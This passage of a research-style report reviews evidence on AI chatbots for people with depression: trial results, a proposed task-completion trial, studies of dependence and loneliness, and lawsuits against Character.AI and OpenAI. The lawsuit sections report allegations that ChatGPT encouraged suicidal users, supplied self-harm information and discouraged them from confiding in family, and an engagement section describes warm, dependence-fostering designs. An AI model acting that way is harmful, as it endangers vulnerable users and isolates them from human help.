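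Users judged the generative version's summary of their problem correct 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the version that used fixed rules. They were no more satisfied with it, though, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's symptoms changed. The company's staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. That review was a useful check on the software's behavior, but it can't show whether the software helped users.

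### The closest anyone has come to counting tasks

Slingshot AI makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 305 Ash users with raised depression or anxiety scores for ten weeks. At the start, each person named three personal goals and rated their importance and difficulty. Of the 218 people who reported back after six weeks, 73 (33.5%) had fully achieved their goals, 135 (61.9%) had made progress and 10 had made none. Scores also improved on a questionnaire about activity and avoidance, drawn from behavioural activation.

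This comes closest to the right question but can't answer it, because there was no comparison group. A third of any group of adults might achieve their goals in six weeks. Users also rated themselves, and a personal goal can be as vague as feeling closer to one's family. The sample was favourable too, because the analysis included only people who had completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, which excluded those who gave up at once. Even so, when the researchers grouped users by how their symptoms, activity and social support changed together, 48% fell into a group labelled non-responders.

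Goal ratings are still worth adopting because they let each person decide what matters, which no standard questionnaire can do. They would be more convincing if the goals had deadlines and someone other than the user checked the result.

### What the pooled trials add

Reviewers can combine small trials in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Trials use different questionnaires, so reviewers first convert each result into a standardised mean difference. They subtract the comparison group's average score from the chatbot group's and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. A negative number means the chatbot group had fewer symptoms than the comparison group.

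Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, did this for adolescents and young adults. Across 17 comparisons, the difference for depression was −0.43 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.62 to −0.23. That is about two points on the PHQ-9 if its standard deviation is five points, as it roughly was in the Limbic trial. The average chatbot user would have fewer symptoms than about 67% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if chatbots had no effect.

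That average comes mostly from trials of older technology. Of the 31 trials in the review, 18 used chatbots that followed fixed rules, ten used chatbots that picked replies from a stored set, and only three tested chatbots that generate their own replies. For depression, the generative chatbots' average effect looked large but was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Results also depended on the comparison group, and trials that compared a chatbot with an active alternative such as usual treatment found no significant difference in overall distress. More than half of the 31 trials lost over a fifth of their chatbot users, and there were signs that small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

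Two later reviews of adults find nearly the same average but disagree about how far to trust it. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials and found a statistically significant difference of −0.40. A repeat search in August 2026 added no trials. The review includes neither the Therabot trial nor the Limbic app trial, although both seem to fit its criteria. The Limbic result would have pulled the average towards zero.

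Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, pooled 11 trials using a more cautious method suited to small numbers of trials, and got −0.46. Their margin of error ran from −1.02 to 0.10, which includes zero, so they call the effect not significant, even though the paper prints a P value of .01 that contradicts the interval. They also estimated that a new trial might find anything from a very large benefit to a moderate worsening. A builder can't take −0.4 as a forecast for a new product because the average covers chatbots, users and comparison groups that differ too much.

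### What people with depression value and distrust

Researchers can learn little from scores about why someone follows or ignores an assistant's suggestion. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues interviewed 17 American adults clinically diagnosed with depression while they tried Zenny, a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The team gave participants everyday situations to work through, including setting small goals, getting out of the house and telling someone they trust about their depression.

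Several participants liked how Zenny broke things down into steps. One woman said it reminded her that nobody reaches the stars in one jump and that each step builds confidence. Another told Zenny that she had plenty of ideas for activities but that "follow-through is difficult". Zenny advised her, among other things, to be kind to herself if she didn't finish, which she found reassuring. A product team that relied on her satisfaction would count this as a success, but the interview ended without anyone learning whether she later completed an activity.

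Most of the complaints were about advice that didn't fit. Zenny told a woman with fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain, to stay active. It suggested an insurer's website to someone who knew from experience that the site listed whoever was in the network, good or bad. Participants noticed that it tended to give a list before asking any questions. One got better suggestions only after telling it to ask about his hobbies first. Another said chatbots should understand the person and then offer practical steps in order, which is close to the procedure for Daniel's letter.

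Participants also worried about accuracy. One recalled that ChatGPT had once given her a greatly exaggerated figure for suicide deaths among people with a particular diagnosis. Many missed the concern a person would show. One called the chatbot "half the puzzle" and said that it supplies information, while the other half is a friend who is worried about you.

An assistant needs to know more about a person to give advice that fits them better, but participants were reluctant to share more. They feared that companies would use or sell what they wrote, and one said that in the wrong hands it could ruin someone's life and reputation. Some protected themselves by using private browsing or a second email address, or by keeping their questions vague. Vague questions lead to vague answers, so weak privacy can make the practical help worse even if no data leaks.

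These 17 people had all used chatbots before and were mostly women, so their answers can't show how common these views are. The situations were also hypothetical. Their answers still suggest what researchers should ask participants in a trial, such as whether the advice fitted their circumstances and what they had held back.

### From fewer symptoms to finished tasks

The trials provide weak evidence that assistants cause PHQ-9 scores to fall, and hardly any that a fall leads to finished tasks. A company whose users' scores fell by four points in six weeks would therefore have little basis for concluding that its assistant helps depressed people get things done.

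Depression often lifts by itself, and people tend to sign up for help when they feel worst, so their next measurement is likely to be better whatever they do. In the Limbic trial, the workbook group improved by 2.7 points after reading for an average of 16 minutes in total over six weeks. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the material did some good, because people who spent longer on it improved faster. But improving could also have led people to spend longer on it, since people who are getting better have more energy to open an app.

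A comparison group accounts for natural recovery, but using a waiting list can bias the results. People on the list know they have missed out, and some may put off other steps because they expect help later. People given the chatbot may expect to improve, and they rate their own symptoms. These effects may explain part of Therabot's large advantage, and Heinz and colleagues call for a trial against an active alternative. The Limbic trial included one and found no advantage for the chatbot.

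The evidence that chatbots improve everyday functioning as well as mood is weaker still. In the ChatMind and ChatGPT trial, depression scores fell, but scores on the scale that covers daily impairment did not change significantly. In the Limbic trial, functioning improved equally with and without the chatbot. These results don't rule out a benefit in everyday life, because the first trial was small and the second had no untreated group. Neither trial was designed to help people finish particular tasks. An assistant designed for that might do better on tasks than on symptoms, and the existing trials would not have shown this.

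The periods of use, from two weeks to three months, were also too short to show whether someone keeps up with bills through the winter or manages next year's tax return. Use fades quickly, too. Limbic's users opened the app about three times in the first week and once in the sixth. Long and frequent use carries risks, so a company shouldn't treat time spent as a benefit.

Dropout can make a product look more effective than it is if the most depressed users are the ones who leave. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* describes a trial with 285 participants. Those who had dropped out by the one-month follow-up had started with an average PHQ-9 depression score of 9.6, compared with 7.0 for those who stayed, and more of the dropouts came from the chatbot group.

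Trials that report no serious harm have usually studied the people least likely to come to it, because many people at risk were excluded. McFadyen and colleagues excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm. The Woebot study excluded people who had suicidal thoughts and a plan or intent, and anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year. The Ash study excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, and the Therabot trial excluded those in treatment for active suicidality, according to Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the trial's registration. There are good ethical reasons for such rules, but general-purpose assistants don't screen their users, and some of the Essen clinic's patients had turned to one in circumstances that these rules exclude.

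Everyone who wrote up the Woebot trial worked for Woebot Health, and employees of Limbic and Slingshot AI wrote the papers on their own products. Dartmouth both built Therabot and paid for its trial. Companies choose the comparison, trial length and outcome measure, and a favourable choice of any of these can affect the result more than a calculation error. This doesn't make the results false, and Limbic published a finding that was unfavourable to its app.

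ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in Kuta's trial, and the models available at the end of 2026 are far more capable. They would probably read Daniel's letter more accurately and ask him better questions. Whether he would then open the next letter depends on him, and only a test could show if he would.

### A trial that would answer the question

In a fairly simple trial, researchers could recruit adults with depression who have at least one overdue task and ask each person to name the one that matters most. Before random assignment, they would have to write down with each participant what counts as finished and by when, for example "the tax office has received the form within four weeks". Otherwise an assistant could raise its success rate by steering people towards easier tasks.

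Half the participants would then get an assistant set up for task scaffolding. The other half would get a worksheet that teaches the same method: find the obstacle, choose a small first step, set a time, and plan for what might go wrong. If the assistant group finished more tasks, the conversation would probably be the reason.

After four weeks, someone who doesn't know which group each participant was in would check for proof that the task was done, such as a confirmation email or a receipt. Given what Zenny's users said about privacy, participants should be able to black out everything except the date and the recipient. The analysis would count only one task per person, because several tasks finished by the same person are not independent successes.

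The number of people depends on how big a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. Suppose 40% would finish the task with the worksheet, and that a rise to 55% would make the assistant worth having. Nobody knows the true starting figure, so a small pilot should check it first. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when none exists (the significance level), and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The standard formula turns these into the values 1.96 and 0.84. With 0.475 as the average of the two completion rates, the number needed in each group is:

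n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45)]² ÷ (0.55 − 0.40)²

The numerator is about 3.88 and the denominator is 0.0225, which gives 173 people per group, or 346 altogether. If researchers expect to lose touch with 30% of them, they need to recruit 248 per group. Smaller differences take many more people to detect, and a rise from 40% to 50% would require 388 per group before any drop-out. Adding a third group that receives only its usual care would let researchers test whether the worksheet itself helps. Comparing the assistant with both alternatives, with the 5% allowance for error split between the two comparisons, would require about 210 people per group to detect the same 15-point difference.

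None of this is out of reach. Limbic recruited 540 people and Dahne's team 649, so either could have run the two-group version.

The researchers should record PHQ-9 and functioning scores as well, to find out whether mood improves when tasks get done. They should note who did each task, because a form that an agent submitted is a different result from one that Daniel filled in. They should also log mistakes such as a misread deadline, which could leave someone worse off than if they'd had no help. Testing people after six months on a new task, without the assistant, would show whether they had learned to start on their own.

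The trial should include people with suicidal thoughts, since they will be among the product's users, and should have clinicians on call and a procedure for stepping in. The 15 interventions in the Therabot trial give some idea of the staffing needed. A university or health service should run the trial, publish the plan beforehand and use the same version of the model throughout. The company would supply the software but have no say over whether the results are published.

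## Keeping people from depending on the assistant

Suppose that after four months Daniel answers his letters on time, always with the assistant's help. The assistant may be a useful aid, or he may have lost the ability or confidence to answer them alone. Two other worries about dependence are that the assistant will replace human company and that Daniel will put off treatment because he feels he is already getting help. Any of these three problems can happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

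To find out whether people lose the ability to do tasks themselves, researchers have to take the assistant away and compare its users with similar people who never had it. To find out whether a chatbot affects people's social lives, they would randomly assign people to use one or not, then measure loneliness and time spent with others. To find out whether it affects treatment, they would use the same random assignment and check appointment records, because people misremember how often they saw a therapist. Researchers can't answer these questions from how often someone uses the assistant, since people may use it daily only because it works. The best studies so far come close to these designs, but mostly with people who were not depressed.

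### Ability and persistence once the help stops

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked on fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give them the answer if they typed "answer?". After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more. People who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping is a fair measure of giving up.

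That experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak solvers from the unaided group but kept those who had copied from GPT-5. In the second experiment, they instead tested everyone's skill with fractions beforehand. The gap shrank, with the assisted group solving 71% and the unaided group 77%, and there was no significant difference in skipping. The gaps were larger in the third experiment, which used reading comprehension. The assisted group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the unaided group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

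Results also varied with what people asked the assistant for. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly got answers from it later solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI, and gave up no more often than those people did. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison can't prove that hints are safer, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bastani in which using GPT-4 made high school students worse at maths when they later worked without it, while a version set up as a tutor did less harm.

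The researchers suggest two reasons why people give up. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than it used to. People who never struggle also don't find out what they can manage. The second reason could matter more in depression, because people who already think they are useless get no evidence that they are wrong.

All of this happened within about 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again the next day. Fraction problems are also a poor model of Daniel's problem, because he knows how to open an envelope but can't bring himself to start.

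### Loneliness and time with other people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most cited study on loneliness and came from MIT and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after allowing for their scores at the start.

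Despite the random assignment, this finding is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. People who were growing lonelier may have talked to ChatGPT for longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot. As daily use rose, emotional dependence rose more steeply with impersonal topics than with freely chosen ones, so people may become attached even to an assistant that only helps with paperwork.

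Two smaller trials did have comparison groups. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the university's study of 296 new students. For two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The bot improved students' mood after a chat but did no more for loneliness than the journal.

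*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared Replika, a companion chatbot, with word games. Over 21 days, the chatbot had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), however, reports that companion apps can relieve loneliness, and Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the benefit as equal to that of human interaction.

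Harm might take longer than a few weeks to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. This is consistent with chatbots replacing time with people, but all three were measured at the same survey, so low well-being could have come first.

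*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four countries. It found links between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. Rising chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they later felt.

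*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest experiment. The researchers altered the internal calculations of a Llama model to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones made people about 6 points sadder (out of 100) when conversations ended and about 6 points keener on AI companionship in future. The warmer versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as an early signal of dependency.

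### Why surveys can't show whether AI use worsens depression

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 US adults in the spring of 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* and found that 10.3% used AI every day. Compared with people who never used it, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression and scored about one point higher on the PHQ-9. This link appeared for personal use but not for work or school use.

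These figures could arise because AI use makes people more depressed, or because depressed people who can't sleep or can't face their post turn to AI more often. Losing a job could also produce them, since it can leave someone with both a low mood and long days at a computer. People took the survey only once, reporting their AI use and mood together, so the data don't show which came first. Adjusting for income, age and education removes only the influence of things the survey measured, and a larger sample would only measure the same link more precisely. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit either direction equally well.

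*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), by the same team, used repeated surveys to imitate a randomised trial. It compared later depression in people who used AI several times a week with that in people who used it less. The frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on the PHQ-9, with a margin of error from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher, which makes a large average harm unlikely. But only 16.3% of the 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up, and an average across all adults could hide harm to a few vulnerable people.

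What people use AI for may matter more than how often they use it. Among Chinese university students, *Beyond Frequency* found no link between overall use and depressive symptoms, but slightly more symptoms among those who used AI for help with writing. Depressed students may need more help to write, so this finding doesn't show that using AI for writing lowers people's mood.

### Putting off treatment

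Of the 511 AI users in Ueda's US survey who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28.4% said they had gone less often since they started using AI for the same purpose, and 14.3% said more often. Among heavy users, 42 of 83 went less often. Of the 145 people who went less often, 118 were no longer in treatment, and some may have stopped because they were better or couldn't pay, rather than because they had replaced therapy with AI. Among those still in counselling, 25.6% had increased their visits and 15.7% had reduced them.

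A national poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 42% of people who had used AI for mental health information later followed up with a mental health professional. The figure for physical health was 58%. The poll doesn't show how many of those who didn't follow up needed to see a professional. About one in five of all those who used AI for health information gave the cost of care as a major reason, and nearly as many gave the lack of a provider or an appointment. These people might not have received care even without AI, in which case using it didn't delay their care.

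The worry is still reasonable, because most of the depressed users in the German survey thought AI had made a visit to a doctor or psychotherapist unnecessary. No study in this report has checked such beliefs against appointment records.

### Reliance as with any other aid

Someone with poor eyesight relies on glasses every day, and nobody asks them to practise without them. On this view, Daniel should be compared with himself before he had help, when the tax letter sat under the magazines for three weeks, not with a man who opens his letters alone. Liu's participants could already do fractions, so using the assistant took away practice they would otherwise have had, whereas a person who would have done nothing loses no practice and avoids the late fee.

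For many people, the alternative to an AI assistant is almost no support. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected accounts from 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, many because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening someone. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who used AI for support. The most common reason was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62.4%), and 40.1% had nobody they trusted to talk to.

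The comparison with glasses has weaknesses. Depression often lifts, so an assistant may be more like crutches, which help for some weeks but hinder recovery if the person never puts weight on the injured leg again. The person may also lose practice and a sense of achievement by handing over a task, whereas glasses don't harm the eyes. A company can also raise the assistant's price, change how it behaves or withdraw it.

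The argument is therefore strongest for necessary tasks with deadlines, and for people whose depression has lasted for years. It does not cover companionship or treatment, because an assistant that took the place of Daniel's sister or doctor would leave him with less help than before. If he gets more done with the assistant, still sees people and is content to rely on it for paperwork, the company has no good reason to wean him off it, but should offer to reduce the help and let him decide.

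### Signs that help has become dependence

Changes in what Daniel does without the assistant are a better sign of dependence than how often he opens it. He might ask for the first step of a job he did alone last month, want approval for trivial decisions, or need smaller and smaller steps while his mood is steady. If he keeps talking long after the task is finished, turns down an invitation so he can keep talking, or seems upset when conversations end even though he enjoys them less, the assistant may be replacing other people's company. Cancelling an appointment, or saying he no longer needs one, suggests that he is putting off treatment.

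Not telling a therapist about chatbot use is too common to be a strong sign of dependence. Bernaerts and colleagues found that 64% of the chatbot users in treatment had not told their therapist.

Researchers have not validated any of these signs as a test for dependence, and worsening depression can cause most of them. The assistant should therefore ask Daniel about the change, perhaps by saying that he used to manage these letters himself and asking whether something has become harder. If his depression is worse, he needs more help for now, and probably a doctor.

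### Reducing the prompts

When Daniel wants to do more alone, the assistant can withdraw its help in stages.

| Stage | The assistant | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes a first step, agrees a time and checks back | Does the step |
| 2 | Offers two possible first steps | Chooses one and does it |
| 3 | Asks what the first step is | Names the step and the time |
| 4 | Asks only when he will start | Plans and does the task |
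| 5 | Sends no prompts, but answers if he asks | Starts by himself |

He might move down a stage after finishing three tasks and back up after missing one, without the assistant suggesting that he has failed. Each kind of task can have its own stage, because he may handle the bank alone but still need a first step for the tax office. At every stage, a hint is better than a finished answer if time allows. For example, the assistant could ask him what the second paragraph of a letter requires him to do before it offers a summary.

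Daniel should know about each change beforehand. Liu's participants lost their assistant without warning, which may have made the final problems more discouraging. Every couple of weeks, he could also pick one easy task, guess from 0 to 10 how hard it will be, and then try it without help. If it turns out easier than he guessed, he has learned something about what he can do. No one appears to have run a trial of such a schedule with depressed people, so a company should treat the three tasks and the five stages as a first guess and test them.

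### When to suggest another person

The assistant should help Daniel find someone when a task keeps failing, and should also suggest that he contact someone when the same worry returns in several conversations or he mentions that he hasn't spoken to anyone for days. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting anyone, though nearly everyone who had received them approved of them. This doesn't prove that suggesting a friend works, because chatbots may suggest friends to people who already have them. There is still little to lose by trying it, as long as it adds to professional help rather than replacing it.

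Advice to talk to someone is little use to a person who is afraid of being a burden. The assistant can suggest a small, specific request, which is easier to make, such as asking their sister for a five-minute call. It can also suggest that they ask about her week. The UBC researchers think texting a fellow student helped partly because the students could give support as well as receive it, which they can't do with a chatbot.

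The assistant can break seeing a doctor into steps, such as finding the surgery's number and writing down three things to say. If Daniel already has a therapist, the assistant can help him write the therapist a short note about what he uses the assistant for. Fear may stop someone from seeking help. In Varadarajan's survey, 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional, and one woman worried that nobody would look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if a hospital admitted her. She would need a plan for his care before a phone number could help her.

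### How rewarding long use works against all this

The ratings used in training usually cover single replies or short conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Training on first impressions therefore favours a warm manner that people later tire of but may still miss when it is gone. If the company then keeps whichever version brings the most minutes of use and return visits, it favours that manner further.

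Such a measure counts Daniel's progress as a loss, because he uses the assistant less when he starts tasks alone, spends an evening with his sister or takes his worries to a therapist. A product team that wants longer sessions has reason to make the assistant supply the whole answer, end each reply with another question and present itself as a confidant. Varadarajan and colleagues found that users relied more on AI when it acted like a therapist, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking. These are correlations, but a company can remove all three behaviors without making the assistant worse at paperwork.

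An assistant can also act less like a friend. Kirk's participants rated the warmer versions no more helpful than the colder ones. But too much coldness can upset people. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A sensible middle course is for the assistant to be polite without claiming to have feelings or to miss the user.

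The company also needs a different measure of success, such as the share of tasks that people start without a prompt from the assistant. It would have to ask users about this now and then, because someone who has stopped opening the app may be managing well or may have given up.

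## Establishing what harm has occurred

The most serious accusation against AI assistants is that they have contributed to users' deaths. Families have been suing AI companies over this since 2024, and state governments began suing in 2026. As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether a chatbot caused a death, so most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the plaintiffs' allegations and the companies' denials.

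A complaint sets out what the plaintiffs intend to prove. If the company asks the judge to dismiss it, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a legal claim. A refusal to dismiss therefore doesn't mean that the company did anything wrong. A settlement normally ends the case without a finding for either side.

### Character.AI and Google

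Character.AI runs an app on which users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the app. She alleged that the app's design was defective and that the companies had failed to warn users of the danger. Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output, and Google said it had not designed or run the app.

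A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, as Dupré reported in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the May 2025 ruling let the claims about design and warnings proceed but left open whether a chatbot is legally a "product". The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court had considered the merits. Garcia's case showed that a family's claim of this kind could survive a motion to dismiss, but it produced no finding about whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

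### The families' cases against OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from their lawyers. Their claims include negligence and strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

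OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also blamed "misuse" of the product and pointed out that its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm.

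OpenAI's count and the parents' allegations could both be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and do harm in the next. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more than Adam did. The organisation advised the family's lawyers, and its figure may include messages that recommended help, since the main US crisis line has the word "suicide" in its name. Assessing the harm therefore requires reading the conversations rather than relying on either count.

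Seven more suits followed in November 2025, according to Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). Relatives brought four over a death, and the plaintiffs in the other three sued over harm to themselves. In one of the four, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model. The plaintiffs blame features they say made users dependent, such as a memory that stored intimate details, a humanlike manner and a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt.

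In February 2026 a judge put 12 cases, including the Raines', into a single proceeding, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). None appears to have gone to trial. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so the strict rules on defective products don't apply. The families answer that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design choice and therefore a defect.

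One of the later plaintiffs, Kristie Carrier of Canada, sued in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, aged 24. She alleges that Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never passed the conversations to a human reviewer. By her account, ChatGPT at first told Alice to contact crisis services, and behaved more like a friend or therapist after OpenAI made its replies sound more human. *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version Alice used is no longer available. That matters for judging today's ChatGPT, but it does not establish whether the old version contributed to Alice's death.

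Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced changes to help the chatbot recognise distress. His father's case may therefore test safeguards that did not exist when Adam Raine died. Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into dark philosophical discussions, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) add that Mathias had no history of mental health problems. If so, OpenAI could not point to earlier suicidal thoughts as it did with Adam. But teenagers often hide such thoughts, and a family may not know.

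Some of the suits concern delusions as well as suicide. In July 2026 a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In a federal case over a murder-suicide, OpenAI argued that the claims were too similar to those in a state case, but the judge disagreed in April 2026 and let both cases continue, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI was at fault.

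### What the plaintiffs say ChatGPT did

Most of the alleged conduct is of four kinds.

| Alleged conduct | Examples from the complaints |
|---|---|
| Supplying information | The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed instructions. |
| Encouraging | Carrier alleges that it validated her daughter's suicidal thoughts. |
| Helping with preparations | Habib alleges that it helped his son schedule social media posts to appear after his death. |
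| Discouraging the user from telling others | The Raines allege that it discouraged their son from confiding in his family. Carrier alleges that it criticised her daughter's partner and crisis lines. |

A complete chat log can largely show whether ChatGPT supplied information or scheduled a post. Encouragement is harder to judge from an excerpt, because a sentence that accepts someone's pain can be good support in one conversation and approval of a plan in another. Checking Carrier's claim that nobody reviewed her daughter's conversations requires OpenAI's internal records, which her lawyers can request before trial.

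The alleged help with preparations comes closest to task scaffolding. An assistant would normally schedule a post when asked, but here the danger came from the reason for the request.

### Florida and the other states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses the company of offering guidance on self-harm, providing information to school shooters and addicting young users. He had already widened an investigation of the company to consider criminal charges, according to Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

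On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply during the case. He argued that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). The order would stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The case was still pending in the autumn. OpenAI says in general that it trains its models to direct people who express an intention to harm themselves towards help.

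Eight more states filed suits on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also object to the collection of children's data. A state might be able to prove that a company misled the public without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death. Even if the states win, the cases may therefore reveal little about how many people OpenAI's product harmed, though they may reveal a lot about what the company knew.

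### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. A further 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate.

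The company based these figures on what people wrote, and no clinician assessed the users. Someone who is planning suicide but asks only for help with a tax form would not be counted, while a novelist writing a character's farewell might be counted by mistake. Because the true share is so low, even a small error rate can greatly distort the total. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. Outsiders can't check the error rate because the conversations are private.

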